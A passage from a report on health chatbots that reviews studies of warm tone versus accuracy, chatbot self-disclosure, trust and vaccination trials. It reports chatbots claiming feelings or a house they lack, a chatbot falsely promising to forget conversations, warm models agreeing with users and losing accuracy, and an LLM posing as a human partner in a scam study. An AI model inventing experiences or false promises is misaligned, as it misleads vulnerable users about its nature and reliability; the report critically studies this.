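| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between long, varied chats and short factual test questions. When they trained the models on a smaller set of material closer to the tests, medical accuracy stayed within two points of its starting level, even with a warm style.

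This is good evidence that a warm model can still be good at medicine. It doesn't explain away the earlier result, because the cold models were trained on the same conversations and didn't get worse. Shi and colleagues tested medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the models' replies. Warm models did almost as well as the originals on Ibrahim and colleagues' multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so that format may miss errors that appear in conversation.

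The reply also doesn't settle whether warmth makes models agree with false beliefs. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with users through forced choices. The original Llama model chose against the user's view only about 4% of the time, so warmth could hardly have made it agree more. Their tests of honesty, which check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, gave mixed results. With the smaller training set, models trained to be warm throughout were less honest than models trained to match their tone to the task (27% against 42% for Llama, for instance). With the larger set, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies.

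Their experiments with instructions suggest a compromise. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere cut its score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts gave the best score of any instruction they tried. But on Llama, a general instruction to be warm cut accuracy in medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, so an operator would have to test the instruction on its own model.

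Users' emotions can also lower accuracy even in a model that hasn't been made warmer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to test questions. The original Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, with the largest drop for desperate remarks, and it sometimes recommended a crisis service instead of answering. A health authority that tests its chatbot only with calm questions could therefore overestimate how well it will serve frightened people.

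### The case for warmth

The main argument for warmth is that correct advice is useless if a frightened person can't take it in. A blunt "isolate for five days" may be accurate but leave a worried parent too upset to read the exceptions. The CDC's advice to express empathy in an emergency fits this argument. None of the studies above gave frightened people the same correct advice in warm and neutral versions to compare what they remembered or did.

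Whether the benefit would outweigh a loss of accuracy depends on the size of each. Suppose a neutral chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a frightened user follows 60% of its answers, right or wrong. She follows 80% of a warm version's answers. That version is either about 7 percentage points less accurate, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, or just as accurate.

| Chatbot | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
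| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, 90 answers right | 54 | 6 |
| Warm, 83 answers right | 66 | 14 |
| Warm, 90 answers right | 72 | 8 |

If the warm chatbot is less accurate, warmth leads her to follow 12 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the benefit of following a right one, which is unlikely for advice about an infectious disease. If the warm chatbot is just as accurate, she follows 18 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones, so warmth is probably worthwhile.

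An operator can get close to the second case by separating the sympathetic part of a reply from the factual part. Jennifer's volunteers did this by hand in 2020, when they acknowledged the reader's anxiety in replies that an expert had checked. An LLM could write the opening sentence to the worried parent and then show the health authority's isolation rule word for word.

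## What happens when a chatbot talks about itself?

People tend to find a chatbot warmer when it claims to have feelings, and they tell it slightly more about themselves. Few experiments have measured whether they also trust it more, and the results conflict. Many of the chatbot's claims about its feelings are false, which matters more when it gives health advice than when it recommends films.

### Social penetration theory

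In 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory to explain how strangers become close. They argued that a relationship deepens as people disclose more about themselves, in both breadth (how many subjects they discuss) and depth (how private the information is). In their theory, a person is like an onion, with facts such as a job or a home town in the outer layers and the deepest emotions, especially painful ones such as fear, at the core.

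Disclosure also tends to be reciprocal. If a neighbour admits that the outbreak frightens her, you are more likely to admit the same than if she had talked about the weather. Researchers commonly distinguish three levels of disclosure: factual ("I stayed in last week"), cognitive (opinions, such as "I think the rule is sensible"), and emotional ("I felt lonely").

If people treat a chatbot as they treat a neighbour, they might describe their symptoms and worries more fully when it talks about itself, and perhaps trust its advice more.

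### Two conversations with 372 people

In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested this with a mostly scripted chatbot. Blender, a language model far smaller than today's LLMs, usually wrote a short reaction to the user's message, and a scripted line then moved the conversation on. The 372 participants came from Mechanical Turk and described themselves as film lovers. Each had one conversation about films and one about life during the pandemic, in random order. At the end, the chatbot recommended a film or some self-care, such as half an hour outdoors away from technology.

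The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions. Three of them disclosed up to a fixed level:

| Highest level | Films | COVID-19 (on shopping) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Claimed to remember watching the user's favourite film | Had heard that people were shopping online more |
| Cognitive | Also praised the film's character development | Also called online shopping a great idea |
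| Emotional | Also claimed to have felt immersed in the roles | Also claimed to be nervous when its "engineer friends" went out |

The remaining version, called adaptive, started with facts and went deeper only after the user had done so.

Even the factual version of the chatbot claimed a past it didn't have, because it talked about watching *Cast Away*. On COVID-19, however, it mostly reported what "people" were doing and disclosed almost nothing about itself.

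In the COVID-19 conversations, users wrote 9.7 words on average after a factual line from the chatbot, 11.5 after an opinion and 12.4 after an emotional line. They were also more likely to offer opinions or feelings when the chatbot had just done so, though they usually stayed a level or two below it, going up from fact to opinion to emotion. The link was weak, at roughly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true link may be even weaker, because the program that labelled users' replies also read the chatbot's preceding line, and an emotional line could have led it to label the reply as more emotional than it was.

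Participants rated the emotional version warmer than the factual and cognitive versions, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also found it more engaging than the cognitive version, but not significantly more than the factual one. The adaptive version seemed less warm than the emotional one, perhaps because the user had to open up first. One participant loved that the emotional version "empathized with being stuck at home".

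Across both topics, participants enjoyed the recommendation more and considered it more useful and wise when it came from the emotional version rather than the cognitive one, but their intention to follow it was not significantly higher. Liang and colleagues also report that the emotional version had no significant advantage over the factual version on any of these measures, so an operator whose chatbot does not talk about itself has little reason to expect that having it express feelings would make its advice more welcome.

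### How far to believe the results

The study had no scale for trust. It measured "competence", but the questions were about whether the conversation felt coherent, rational and reasonable, and someone can find a chat coherent without thinking the chatbot knows anything about viruses. Warmth is closer to benevolence, which was a weak predictor of trust in the hotline and travel vaccination experiments.

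Liang and colleagues also compared the four versions two at a time, which makes six pairs. They had six ratings of the conversation for each topic and three of the recommendation overall, allowing 90 comparisons, of which four or five would look significant by chance alone. They report about 15 significant differences, probably too many for chance to explain them all, but several only just passed the usual threshold.

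The results on the recommendation are among the weakest. The published degrees of freedom (350, for two groups totaling 176 people) show that the test treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the result for attitude would fall on the threshold for statistical significance and the result for enjoyment would miss it. The abstract of the version published in 2024, *Dialoging Resonance in Human-Chatbot Conversation*, nevertheless describes a higher likelihood of accepting the recommendation.

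Deeper disclosure also made the chatbot's replies longer, because each level added to the one below it. Users may have written more just because the chatbot did. The emotional lines mixed claims about the chatbot's own life with sympathy for the user's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "I was lonely" from that of "that sounds lonely".

### Sympathy or autobiography?

Meng and Dai (2021), in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, separated the effects of emotional support and self-disclosure. Participants discussed something stressful with a chatbot or a person, who offered emotional support, shared something about themselves in return, did both or did neither. Disclosure strengthened the effect of support on worry. But a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than one that didn't respond to the participant's stress at all.

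That makes sense if you imagine telling someone you are afraid of losing your job in quarantine and hearing only about their own week at home. It suggests that a health authority's chatbot should offer sympathy first and may not need to talk about itself.

A 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested the effects of self-disclosure by participants, although researchers also cite it in support of self-disclosure by chatbots. Liang and colleagues, for example, include it in their evidence that such disclosure by chatbots builds trust. Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that participants talked about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. Their partner was always human, but the researchers told some of them that it was a chatbot. Those who talked about their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards their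 partner, and these effects were the same whether they believed the partner was a human or a chatbot. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the number of participants as 98.

This offers another explanation for the warmth in the COVID-19 conversations. The emotional chatbot prompted people to talk a little more about their feelings, and talking about feelings may itself make people warm to the listener. If so, a chatbot could get much of the same effect by asking a good question, without claiming to have feelings.

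### The experiments that measured trust

In *You Go First* (2023), a study from Tilburg University, a person secretly played a chatbot for 86 participants and either did or didn't disclose things in return. Participants who received disclosures trusted the chatbot more and found it more empathetic, but felt no friendlier towards it. The researchers called these findings preliminary.

Later scripted experiments are less encouraging. In *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Yushan Shan (2025) had 94 people play a student under stress. One chatbot disclosed nothing about itself, a second said it had seen many students struggle with exams, and a third claimed to have felt overwhelmed by exams too. Trust and comfort did not differ significantly between them. The third, emotional version made people less willing to open up, the opposite of what reciprocity would predict.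 The thesis is inconsistent about whether each participant talked to one chatbot or all three, so it deserves little weight.

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) found that how a chatbot's talk about itself affects trust depends on the chatbot's picture. In November 2025, they had 193 Korean students talk to a scripted AI counsellor called Cure, whose picture was either a photograph of a woman or a faceless robot. Cure gave its information as plain fact, as a painful experience somebody had told it about, or as its own painful experience. Participants then rated its ability as a counsellor on a seven-point scale.

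With the woman's photograph, trust rose from 3.19 when Cure disclosed nothing to 4.26 when it claimed painful experiences of its own. With the robot picture, trust fell from 4.12 to 3.60, though that drop could be due to chance. Jang and colleagues suggest that claims of deep feeling from a machine clash with people's belief that machines don't feel. A more practical reading is that the human-looking counsellor needed an invented past to earn about as much trust as the robot-looking one earned by disclosing nothing. The experiment did not test chatbots without a picture, although most chatbots have none.

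LLMs can invent a past to suit each user. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, first had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ask people about a work-related worry. For one group, it then created five fictional characters who had faced the same worry, and each user picked one to talk to. A user hoping to go into AI research might get a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to break into the field. In the other groups, GPT-4o had no character and either disclosed nothing or made brief, general remarks about itself.

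Among the 170 people in the analysis, rapport was lowest with no disclosure, higher with general remarks and highest with the tailored character. People also found the tailored character more engaging. However, only that group chose its partner, and choosing may make people more interested. The questionnaire covered rapport and enjoyment but not trust.

| Experiment | What ran the conversation | Participants | Effect of self-disclosure on trust |
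| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | Script with a small language model | 372 | Not measured |
| *You Go First* | A hidden person | 86 | Higher |
| Shan | Script | 94 | No significant difference |
| Jang and colleagues | Script | 193 | Higher with a human photograph, but not with a robot picture |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 170 | Not measured |

None of the experiments that measured trust used an LLM or involved advice about an infectious disease. Operators can expect self-disclosure to make a chatbot seem warmer, at least if the chatbot also offers sympathy, but they can't count on users trusting it more.

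### Is confiding a sign of trust?

Some researchers take what users reveal to a chatbot as a sign that they trust it. This inference has some basis, because a person who admits to breaking quarantine makes herself vulnerable, and Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. In social penetration theory, too, people disclose more as trust grows.

But people also disclose because they have to, since they can't get useful advice about a fever without mentioning it. *Personally speaking* found strong evidence that people disclose things about themselves even to systems built only to carry out tasks.

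People may also disclose because they have little to lose, as travellers sometimes confide in a stranger they won't meet again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger who would forget everything with one that introduced itself as a companion who would remember. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable opening up to the "stranger". When it was about hobbies, the difference disappeared. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a study in which people were more willing to share personal information with an agent run by a machine than with one run by a human, and links such openness to less fear of judgement. People who don't fear a chatbot's judgement may still not trust it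 to know the isolation rules.

A chatbot's picture may affect how much people reveal to it. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023), a chatbot asked 178 people the same personal questions while showing a picture of a woman, a picture of a robot or no picture. People who saw the woman wrote longer and more revealing answers about their greatest fear. Answers to the other three open questions showed no such difference, so the effect is uncertain. Even if it is real, a picture is not a good reason to trust a chatbot more.

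The most direct evidence comes from an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. People disclosed more to the chatbot when it was introduced as human, but they did not rate it significantly more trustworthy. So if a health authority makes its chatbot more personal and then receives longer, franker messages, it should not conclude that people now trust the chatbot's advice. The authority may just have collected more private information than it needed.

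### The chatbot that had a house

In one of the COVID-19 conversations, a user mentioned being stuck at home for a time. The chatbot replied, "I was stuck at my house for a week." The user answered, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!"

Blender probably wrote the line about the house, because the system put Blender's reaction before the scripted text, which in a sample conversation starts with sympathy for people who have to stay at home. Liang and colleagues had added a filter to remove claims that no chatbot could truthfully make, such as liking to eat at home with a wife, but it missed the mention of the house.

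Blender learned from conversations between people, so it can claim to have things a chatbot cannot have, such as a house. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowd workers which of about 900 lines a machine could truthfully say. The workers rejected about a third of Blender's replies and about half the lines from a popular set of personas that developers use to train chatbots, but almost none from conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant. *Mirages* (2023) describes a proposal to train systems not to claim human experiences.

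With newer models, a chatbot's invented past may more often be the operator's choice. In Oh and colleagues' example, GPT-4o gave neutral, general guidance when it had no assigned character, and the false biography came from the researchers' instructions.

### Is it harmless?

One can defend the chatbot's claim about the house as a convention. The user knew they were talking to a chatbot, joked about the claim and then described days of reading and letting the dog in and out. A recorded telephone voice that says "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that" isn't lying in any way that matters. People can also take comfort from characters they know to be fictional, and the users in Oh and colleagues' experiment picked theirs from a list. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, students did not find the conversation any more inappropriate when the counsellor claimed deep pain of its own.

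This defence works well for films, where it doesn't matter whether the chatbot really watched *Titanic*. It is much weaker for health, because people use other people's experiences as evidence. If a chatbot claims that it had the vaccine and felt fine the next day, a hesitant user may count this invented case in the vaccine's favour. A health authority would not present an invented patient as real in a leaflet.

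The defence also depends on users not believing the claim, but some will, especially if they are very young, confused or frightened. Jang and colleagues warn that a human appearance can make invented feelings seem credible, and students found the counsellor with the woman's photograph more authentic when it claimed painful experiences than when it disclosed nothing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested a more extreme deception, in which an LLM posed as a human partner for a week and earned more trust than a human operator who followed the same instructions.

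A different problem is that users who see through the claim may trust the chatbot's advice less. Someone who can't check the isolation rule can easily tell that a chatbot has no house. Knowing that it makes some things up, she may reasonably wonder whether it made up the rule too. None of these experiments tested whether noticing an invented experience lowers trust in a chatbot's advice, so the size of this risk is unknown.

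On balance, the case against letting a health chatbot invent personal experiences is stronger. The measured benefit is mostly extra warmth, which a chatbot can convey honestly. In Gros and colleagues' study, crowd workers judged that a machine could truthfully say about 90% of the lines from sympathetic listeners. Sympathy is mostly about the other person's life, so a chatbot rarely needs to claim experiences of its own to express it.

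### What a chatbot can truthfully disclose

Most invented lines have a true counterpart that does a similar job:

| Invented | Truthful |
| --- | --- |
| "I was stuck at home for a week too." | "A week at home is a long time, especially alone." |
| "I had the vaccine and felt fine." | "Here is how people in the trials felt the next day." |
| "I think masks are a great idea." | "The health department recommends masks here, for these reasons." |
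| "I was worried as well." | "Many people have asked about this today." |

The last truthful line is acceptable only if the operator's records confirm it. A chatbot can also truthfully disclose who runs it, when it last received new guidance, and what happens to the conversation afterwards.

Claims about opinions are less clear-cut, because an LLM can compare the evidence for two options and state which looks better, which is an assessment rather than a memory. Claims about feelings are harder to justify. A scripted chatbot has no feelings. Whether an LLM could have any is disputed, but its statements about its feelings are poor evidence because it learned to write such sentences from people.

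A chatbot's statements about its memory need special care because users may act on them. Cox and colleagues had their "stranger" chatbot promise to forget, but they logged every message for debugging and word counts. They did not read the contents. In an outbreak, a person might admit to visiting a sick relative because of such a promise, and if it were false, it could harm her far more than a chatbot's mention of an imaginary house.

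A chatbot can also pass on real people's experiences. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, students felt closest to the robot-looking counsellor when it retold someone else's painful story (4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.45 when it claimed the pain as its own and 3.25 when it disclosed nothing). The researchers had removed 21 suspicious respondents from that group, so the result needs repeating. The retold stories were scripted, but a health authority could collect true ones, with permission, from people who have been through isolation.

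## Does trust in a chatbot change what people do about their health?

Several trials have found that chatbots get more people vaccinated, especially when they help people find or book a dose. None has shown that trust in the chatbot was the reason. Trials that mostly measured people's opinions found either no effect or one that faded within weeks, and ordinary written material sometimes worked just as well as a chatbot.

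### Four outcomes

Suppose a chatbot tells a father that a vaccine's serious side effects are rare. If he accepts this, his belief has changed. He may then feel more favourable towards the vaccine (an attitude), say that he will get his daughter vaccinated (an intention), and take her to a clinic that records the dose (a behaviour). He can stop at any point, perhaps because he thinks she doesn't need the vaccine, or because the clinic is open only while he is at work. He can also skip steps, for example by booking a dose because her school requires it, even though he still dislikes the vaccine.

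Researchers can easily measure the first three with a questionnaire straight after a chat. But participants can often guess which answer the researchers hope for, and they lose nothing by giving it. Asking people weeks later whether they got vaccinated is better, and checking official records is better still. People can also think better of a recommendation without a clear change in their plans, as happened with the emotional chatbot in the self-disclosure experiment.

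### The French vaccine chatbot

Altay, Hacquin and colleagues tested a scripted chatbot on 701 people in late December 2020, when hardly anyone in France could yet get a COVID-19 vaccine (*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021). The chatbot offered a menu of questions, such as whether the vaccines were safe, with further questions under each answer. Experts had checked its answers to all 51 questions. The control group read 93 words about how vaccines work.

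Among the 338 people who used the chatbot, the number with a positive attitude to the vaccines rose from 145 (43%) to 199 (59%), and the number who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 123 (36%) to 99 (29%). *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a statement from the French national research organisation CNRS, describes these changes as a 37% rise and a 20% fall, relative to the starting numbers. The control group's views barely changed.

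One to two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in attitude or intention, according to a summary of the study by The Communication Initiative. The researchers are inclined to think that the chatbot's effect lasted and the control group caught up, because the French media were full of vaccine news by then. If they are right, the chatbot brought forward a change that would have happened anyway, which could still matter in a fast-moving epidemic. But the effect may instead have worn off, and the data fit both explanations.

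The chatbot also had a large advantage over its control group, because half of its users spent between 5 and 12 minutes with it, while the control group's 93 words take less than a minute to read. Brand and Stafford (2022) removed this advantage in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*. In May 2021, they gave an updated English version of the French answers to 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral. One group chose which four question-and-answer dialogues to read and the other got four at random, both without a chat window.

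In Brand and Stafford's study, refusals fell from 53% to 44% across the two groups, slightly more than in France, and whether people chose the questions made no difference. So the French chatbot may have worked because it gave people more information, which a long leaflet could also do. This fits an earlier experiment they cite on genetically modified food, in which a chatbot changed more minds than a short text but no more than a page with all the same arguments. However, their own study had no group that read nothing, so politeness may explain some of the fall in refusals.

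### An article that beat a chatbot

*Examining the Effects of Conversational Chatbots on Changing Conspiracy Beliefs about Science* (Wang and Tanes-Ehle, 2022) reports a June 2021 test of scripted chatbots on 189 people who accepted or were unsure about a conspiracy theory. For 101 of them, the theory was that someone had engineered the COVID-19 virus with HIV genes and released it on purpose. Participants either read an article against the theory or got the same information from one of two chatbots, only one of which expressed much sympathy with their confusion.

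| Source | Fall in belief (seven-point scale) | Credibility of the source (out of 8) | Pleasantness (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article | 0.52 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| More sympathetic chatbot | 0.18 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Less sympathetic chatbot | 0.03 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

People enjoyed the chatbots more than the article and found them at least as credible, but the article changed their beliefs more. This difference was statistically significant only for the less sympathetic chatbot. Wang and Tanes-Ehle suggest that the chatbots prompted people to argue for their own views by asking what they thought, and then couldn't respond to those arguments because they were scripted. They did not analyse the conversations to check this. An LLM could answer such objections, so this weakness may not apply to today's chatbots.

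The result may also be due to chance. Each group had about 34 people. Among the 88 participants who discussed a climate conspiracy theory instead, the order was reversed, and the article did slightly worst. Wang and Tanes-Ehle measured beliefs only once, immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether even the article's effect lasted.

### Mixed results in Asia and Melbourne

*Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore from February to June 2022, during the Omicron wave. The participants had children or elderly relatives who were unvaccinated or had put off vaccination. Half of the participants used a scripted chatbot for up to a week, and the other half got no chatbot.

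Among Thai parents, 4% of chatbot users lost confidence that the vaccines were effective, compared with 17% of the control group. But the chatbots seemed to do harm in Hong Kong and Singapore. In Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used one became less willing to vaccinate their child, compared with 12% of those who didn't. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccines' safety, compared with 10% of non-users. Lee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may have introduced some parents to worries or rumours they hadn't heard.

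Chance is another possible explanation. Six of the 34 comparisons between users and non-users in the main results looked significant, and one or two probably would have even if the chatbots had no effect. More than 60% of the 2,045 people who enrolled dropped out, which left about 50 in each Singapore group.

Some of the lost confidence may have been justified. Nearly half of the Thai parents without a chatbot became less sure that the vaccines worked against all variants, compared with only 9% of chatbot users, at a time when Omicron was infecting many vaccinated people. Counting every loss of confidence as a failure puts parents who had followed the news in the same category as those who believed a rumour.

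After statistical adjustment, Thai parents who used the chatbot were more likely than non-users to gain confidence that the vaccines were important and prevented severe illness, but less likely to become more willing to vaccinate their own child. In all three places, chatbot users were not significantly more likely than non-users to report that their child or relative had since had a dose.

Cory COVID-Bot was a chatbot designed to encourage people to get tested for COVID-19. Researchers tried it on 59 volunteers in Melbourne during the lockdown of October 2020. Everyone used the chatbot, but one group also saw a short animation about a family separated by COVID-19, and another saw one about exponential growth. People who saw the family animation rated testing as somewhat more important than those who used the chatbot alone. Only 25 people answered whether they would get tested if they had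 symptoms, and neither animation made a significant difference to their answers. The researchers did not record whether participants later took a test.

Cory was also meant to clear up confusion about the lockdown rules. Before and after using it, participants judged 30 reasons for leaving home, such as a walk in a busy park. Afterwards they were more certain about low-risk outings, but not about risky ones. The analysis used only how certain each answer was, not whether it was right, so a person who became surer of a wrong answer would have counted as a success. The study had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

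### Parents and the HPV vaccine

The best comparison of an LLM with official material is a trial on human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 American, British and Canadian parents whose child was unvaccinated or who weren't sure if their child had been vaccinated. The parents took part in spring 2025, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots boost parents’ willingness to vaccinate kids against HPV* dates the trial to 2026, which is when a journal published it.

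The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. One group got no message. The others spent at least three minutes either reading about 600 words from their country's health authority, talking to GPT-4o in its usual style, or talking to GPT-4o in a conversational style with replies of no more than three sentences. The researchers had told the model each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructed it to encourage vaccination. Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Their average rating beforehand was 27 out of 100.

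| Group | Gain in intention straight afterwards (standard deviations, compared with no message) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official material | 0.53 | Still higher | Still higher (0.17) |
| GPT-4o, usual style | 0.48 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| GPT-4o, conversational | 0.33 | Still higher | No significant gain |

GPT-4o in its usual style was no more persuasive than the official page, although it wrote more words, addressed each parent's own worry, held their attention for over a minute longer and was rated as more empathetic. The chatbots may have done slightly worse than the table suggests, because 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but left before giving their answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which would make the chatbots look more persuasive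 than they were if the parents who left were the least persuaded.

No group reported significantly more vaccinations or clicked more often on a link to book one. The chatbots may still have affected behaviour. After 45 days, only 82 parents across the four groups, or about 20 per group, said their child had been vaccinated. With so few, the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile increase of five percentage points.

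The official page had advantages, too. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* quotes Sehgal asking whether hesitant parents would all choose to spend three minutes on a CDC web page. Some who would never open the page might ask a chatbot questions. The American parents read the CDC's material before the agency changed its position on vaccines and autism, so the material might persuade fewer of them now.

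### Trials that counted vaccinations

The largest trial, reported in *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024), used a simple scripted chatbot. In September 2022, the researchers divided 249,705 adults in Chaco province into three equal groups. All had received at least one COVID-19 dose and were due another. One group received a WhatsApp chatbot, one a single WhatsApp reminder, and one nothing. The chatbot told people which dose they were due, found the nearest vaccination centre, asked them to pick a day, reminded them the evening before and sent directions.

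Health ministry records show that 0.7% of people who got no message had their next dose within four weeks, compared with about 1.3% of those who got the reminder and 2.3% of those who got the chatbot. Compared with no message, the chatbot led to one extra vaccination for every 64 people it contacted, at an estimated cost of $46 each. The percentages are low because few people wanted another dose by then. The participants didn't know they were in a trial, so they had no reason to please the researchers.

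The chatbot in Chaco removed practical obstacles to vaccination, such as out-of-date information on where and when to go. It didn't try to persuade people who opposed the vaccine. Brown and colleagues excluded everyone who had never had a dose, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot would work on them.

An LLM chatbot has also increased vaccination uptake. In early 2024, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew its answers from a database checked by experts (*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*). After two weeks, 7.1% of the 1,294 parents given the chatbot had booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents who got only the usual local promotion.

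Most of these successes were bookings, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the other group. Parents had to pay for the vaccine, and the version they preferred had a waiting list of six months or more, so two weeks was too short to see how many bookings led to a dose.

The chatbot raised the parents' knowledge by 0.7 points out of 10, but it did not significantly increase their willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 49% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. Perhaps many parents were already willing and needed only a prompt and some practical information. The doctors and nurses may also have done much of the persuading.

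In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) offered South Asian residents of Hong Kong an app with a scripted chatbot. It explained the vaccines and helped users find a centre and book. Three months after the programme ended, 68% of users had had a flu vaccine, compared with 2% of people on a waiting list for the app. For COVID-19 vaccines, uptake was 2.3% and 0.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

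Confidence in the two vaccines had risen by almost the same amount compared with the control group (1.62 points for flu and 1.61 for COVID-19), so more confidence was not enough to get people vaccinated. About 77% of participants had had COVID-19 in the past year, and some may have felt they didn't need another dose. The flu result is so much larger than in other trials that it needs to be replicated. Wong and colleagues recruited through only six community organisations and assigned people in clusters, so the true effect could be far smaller or larger than their estimate.

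Chatbots may also encourage medical testing. Sehgal and colleagues cite a Chinese trial in which a chatbot raised the rate of HIV self-testing. They also cite a trial in which an LLM made people more willing to do a stool test for bowel cancer, but not to have a colonoscopy, which takes far more effort. None of these trials concerned measles.

### Compared with what?

A chatbot's measured effect depends on what the control group gets. In the Chaco trial, the chatbot raised vaccination by 1.56 percentage points compared with no message, but by 0.99 points compared with a reminder. More than a third of the first increase therefore came from reminding people, which a single text message could have done.

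| Trial | Control group | Last outcome measured | Chatbot's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altay and colleagues | 93 words of text | Attitude and intention after 1–2 weeks | None significant |
| Wang and Tanes-Ehle, on COVID-19 | Article with the same information | Belief, straight afterwards | None, and one chatbot did worse |
| Lee and colleagues | No chatbot | Beliefs, intention and reported vaccination after a week | Mixed |
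| Sehgal and colleagues | No message, or official material | Intention and reported vaccination after 45 days | None significant |
| Hou and colleagues | Usual local promotion | Vaccination or booking after two weeks | 5.3 points |
| Brown and colleagues | No message, or one reminder | Recorded vaccination after four weeks | 1.56 or 0.99 points |
| Wong and colleagues | Waiting list | Vaccination after three months | 66 points for flu, none significant for COVID-19 |

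Except for Brown and colleagues' comparison with a reminder, the clear gains in the table come from comparing a chatbot with little or nothing. In the Chinese HPV trial, coordinators also sent the chatbot group a link every four days, which reminded only those parents of the vaccine several times. If reminders had as much effect there as in Chaco, the chatbot itself added well under 5.3 points.

*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* made a stricter comparison by giving a chatbot to all 374 participants, who were in Hong Kong and aged 65 or older. Only one group's chatbot tailored its messages and answered questions as they came up, and significantly more people in that group got vaccinated against pneumococcal disease. Answering people's questions may therefore work better than sending standard material alone, though the trial can't separate the effect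 of the answers from that of the tailoring.

A health authority deciding what to pay for should care most about how a chatbot compares with its next best option. If people already read a good web page about the vaccine, the HPV trial gives little reason to add a chatbot that only explains it. A comparison with no information at all is more relevant where the alternative is an overloaded phone line.

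### Trust or good arguments?

None of these trials gave people the same arguments from sources they trusted to different degrees and then checked what they did. Researchers would have to do this to show that trust made the difference.

Brand and Stafford suspect that trust mattered in their British study. All participants first read a statement that the two researchers were independent and had no links to drug companies. The French chatbot had offered similar information to anyone who selected "Why should I trust you?", while its control text named no source. But both British groups read the statement, so it can't explain any difference between them, and the French control text was also far shorter. Brand and Stafford acknowledge that their idea needs a direct test.

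Good arguments explain the changes in opinion at least as well as trust does. People who got the same answers changed their minds about equally whether or not they could choose the questions, and parents responded as strongly to an official page as to a more empathetic chatbot. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbots were rated slightly more credible than the article on both topics, but they changed beliefs less than the article did on COVID-19 and slightly more on climate change. Neither trust nor good arguments explain behaviour very well. The Chinese parents booked vaccinations without gaining much confidence, and the chatbot in Chaco gave hardly any arguments.

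Still, an argument about a vaccine usually rests on facts that the listener can't check. If a chatbot tells a father that serious side effects affect one person in a million, the figure gives him a reason to vaccinate only if he believes it. He may therefore need a certain amount of trust to listen to the chatbot at all, but trust beyond that may add little, because his decision then depends on the arguments and on practical matters such as the clinic's opening hours. In most of these trials, the participants had agreed to take part, so many of them probably already trusted the chatbots enough to listen. The chatbots also gave sound advice, so the trials don't show whether people would have followed bad advice as readily.

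In Chaco, where nobody had signed up, only a quarter of the people assigned to the chatbot went beyond its first message. Many of the others were probably busy or didn't want another dose. Some may have distrusted an unexpected WhatsApp message that mentioned their vaccination history, but the researchers didn't ask them.

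## When do people trust a chatbot too much, and why is that worse in an emergency?

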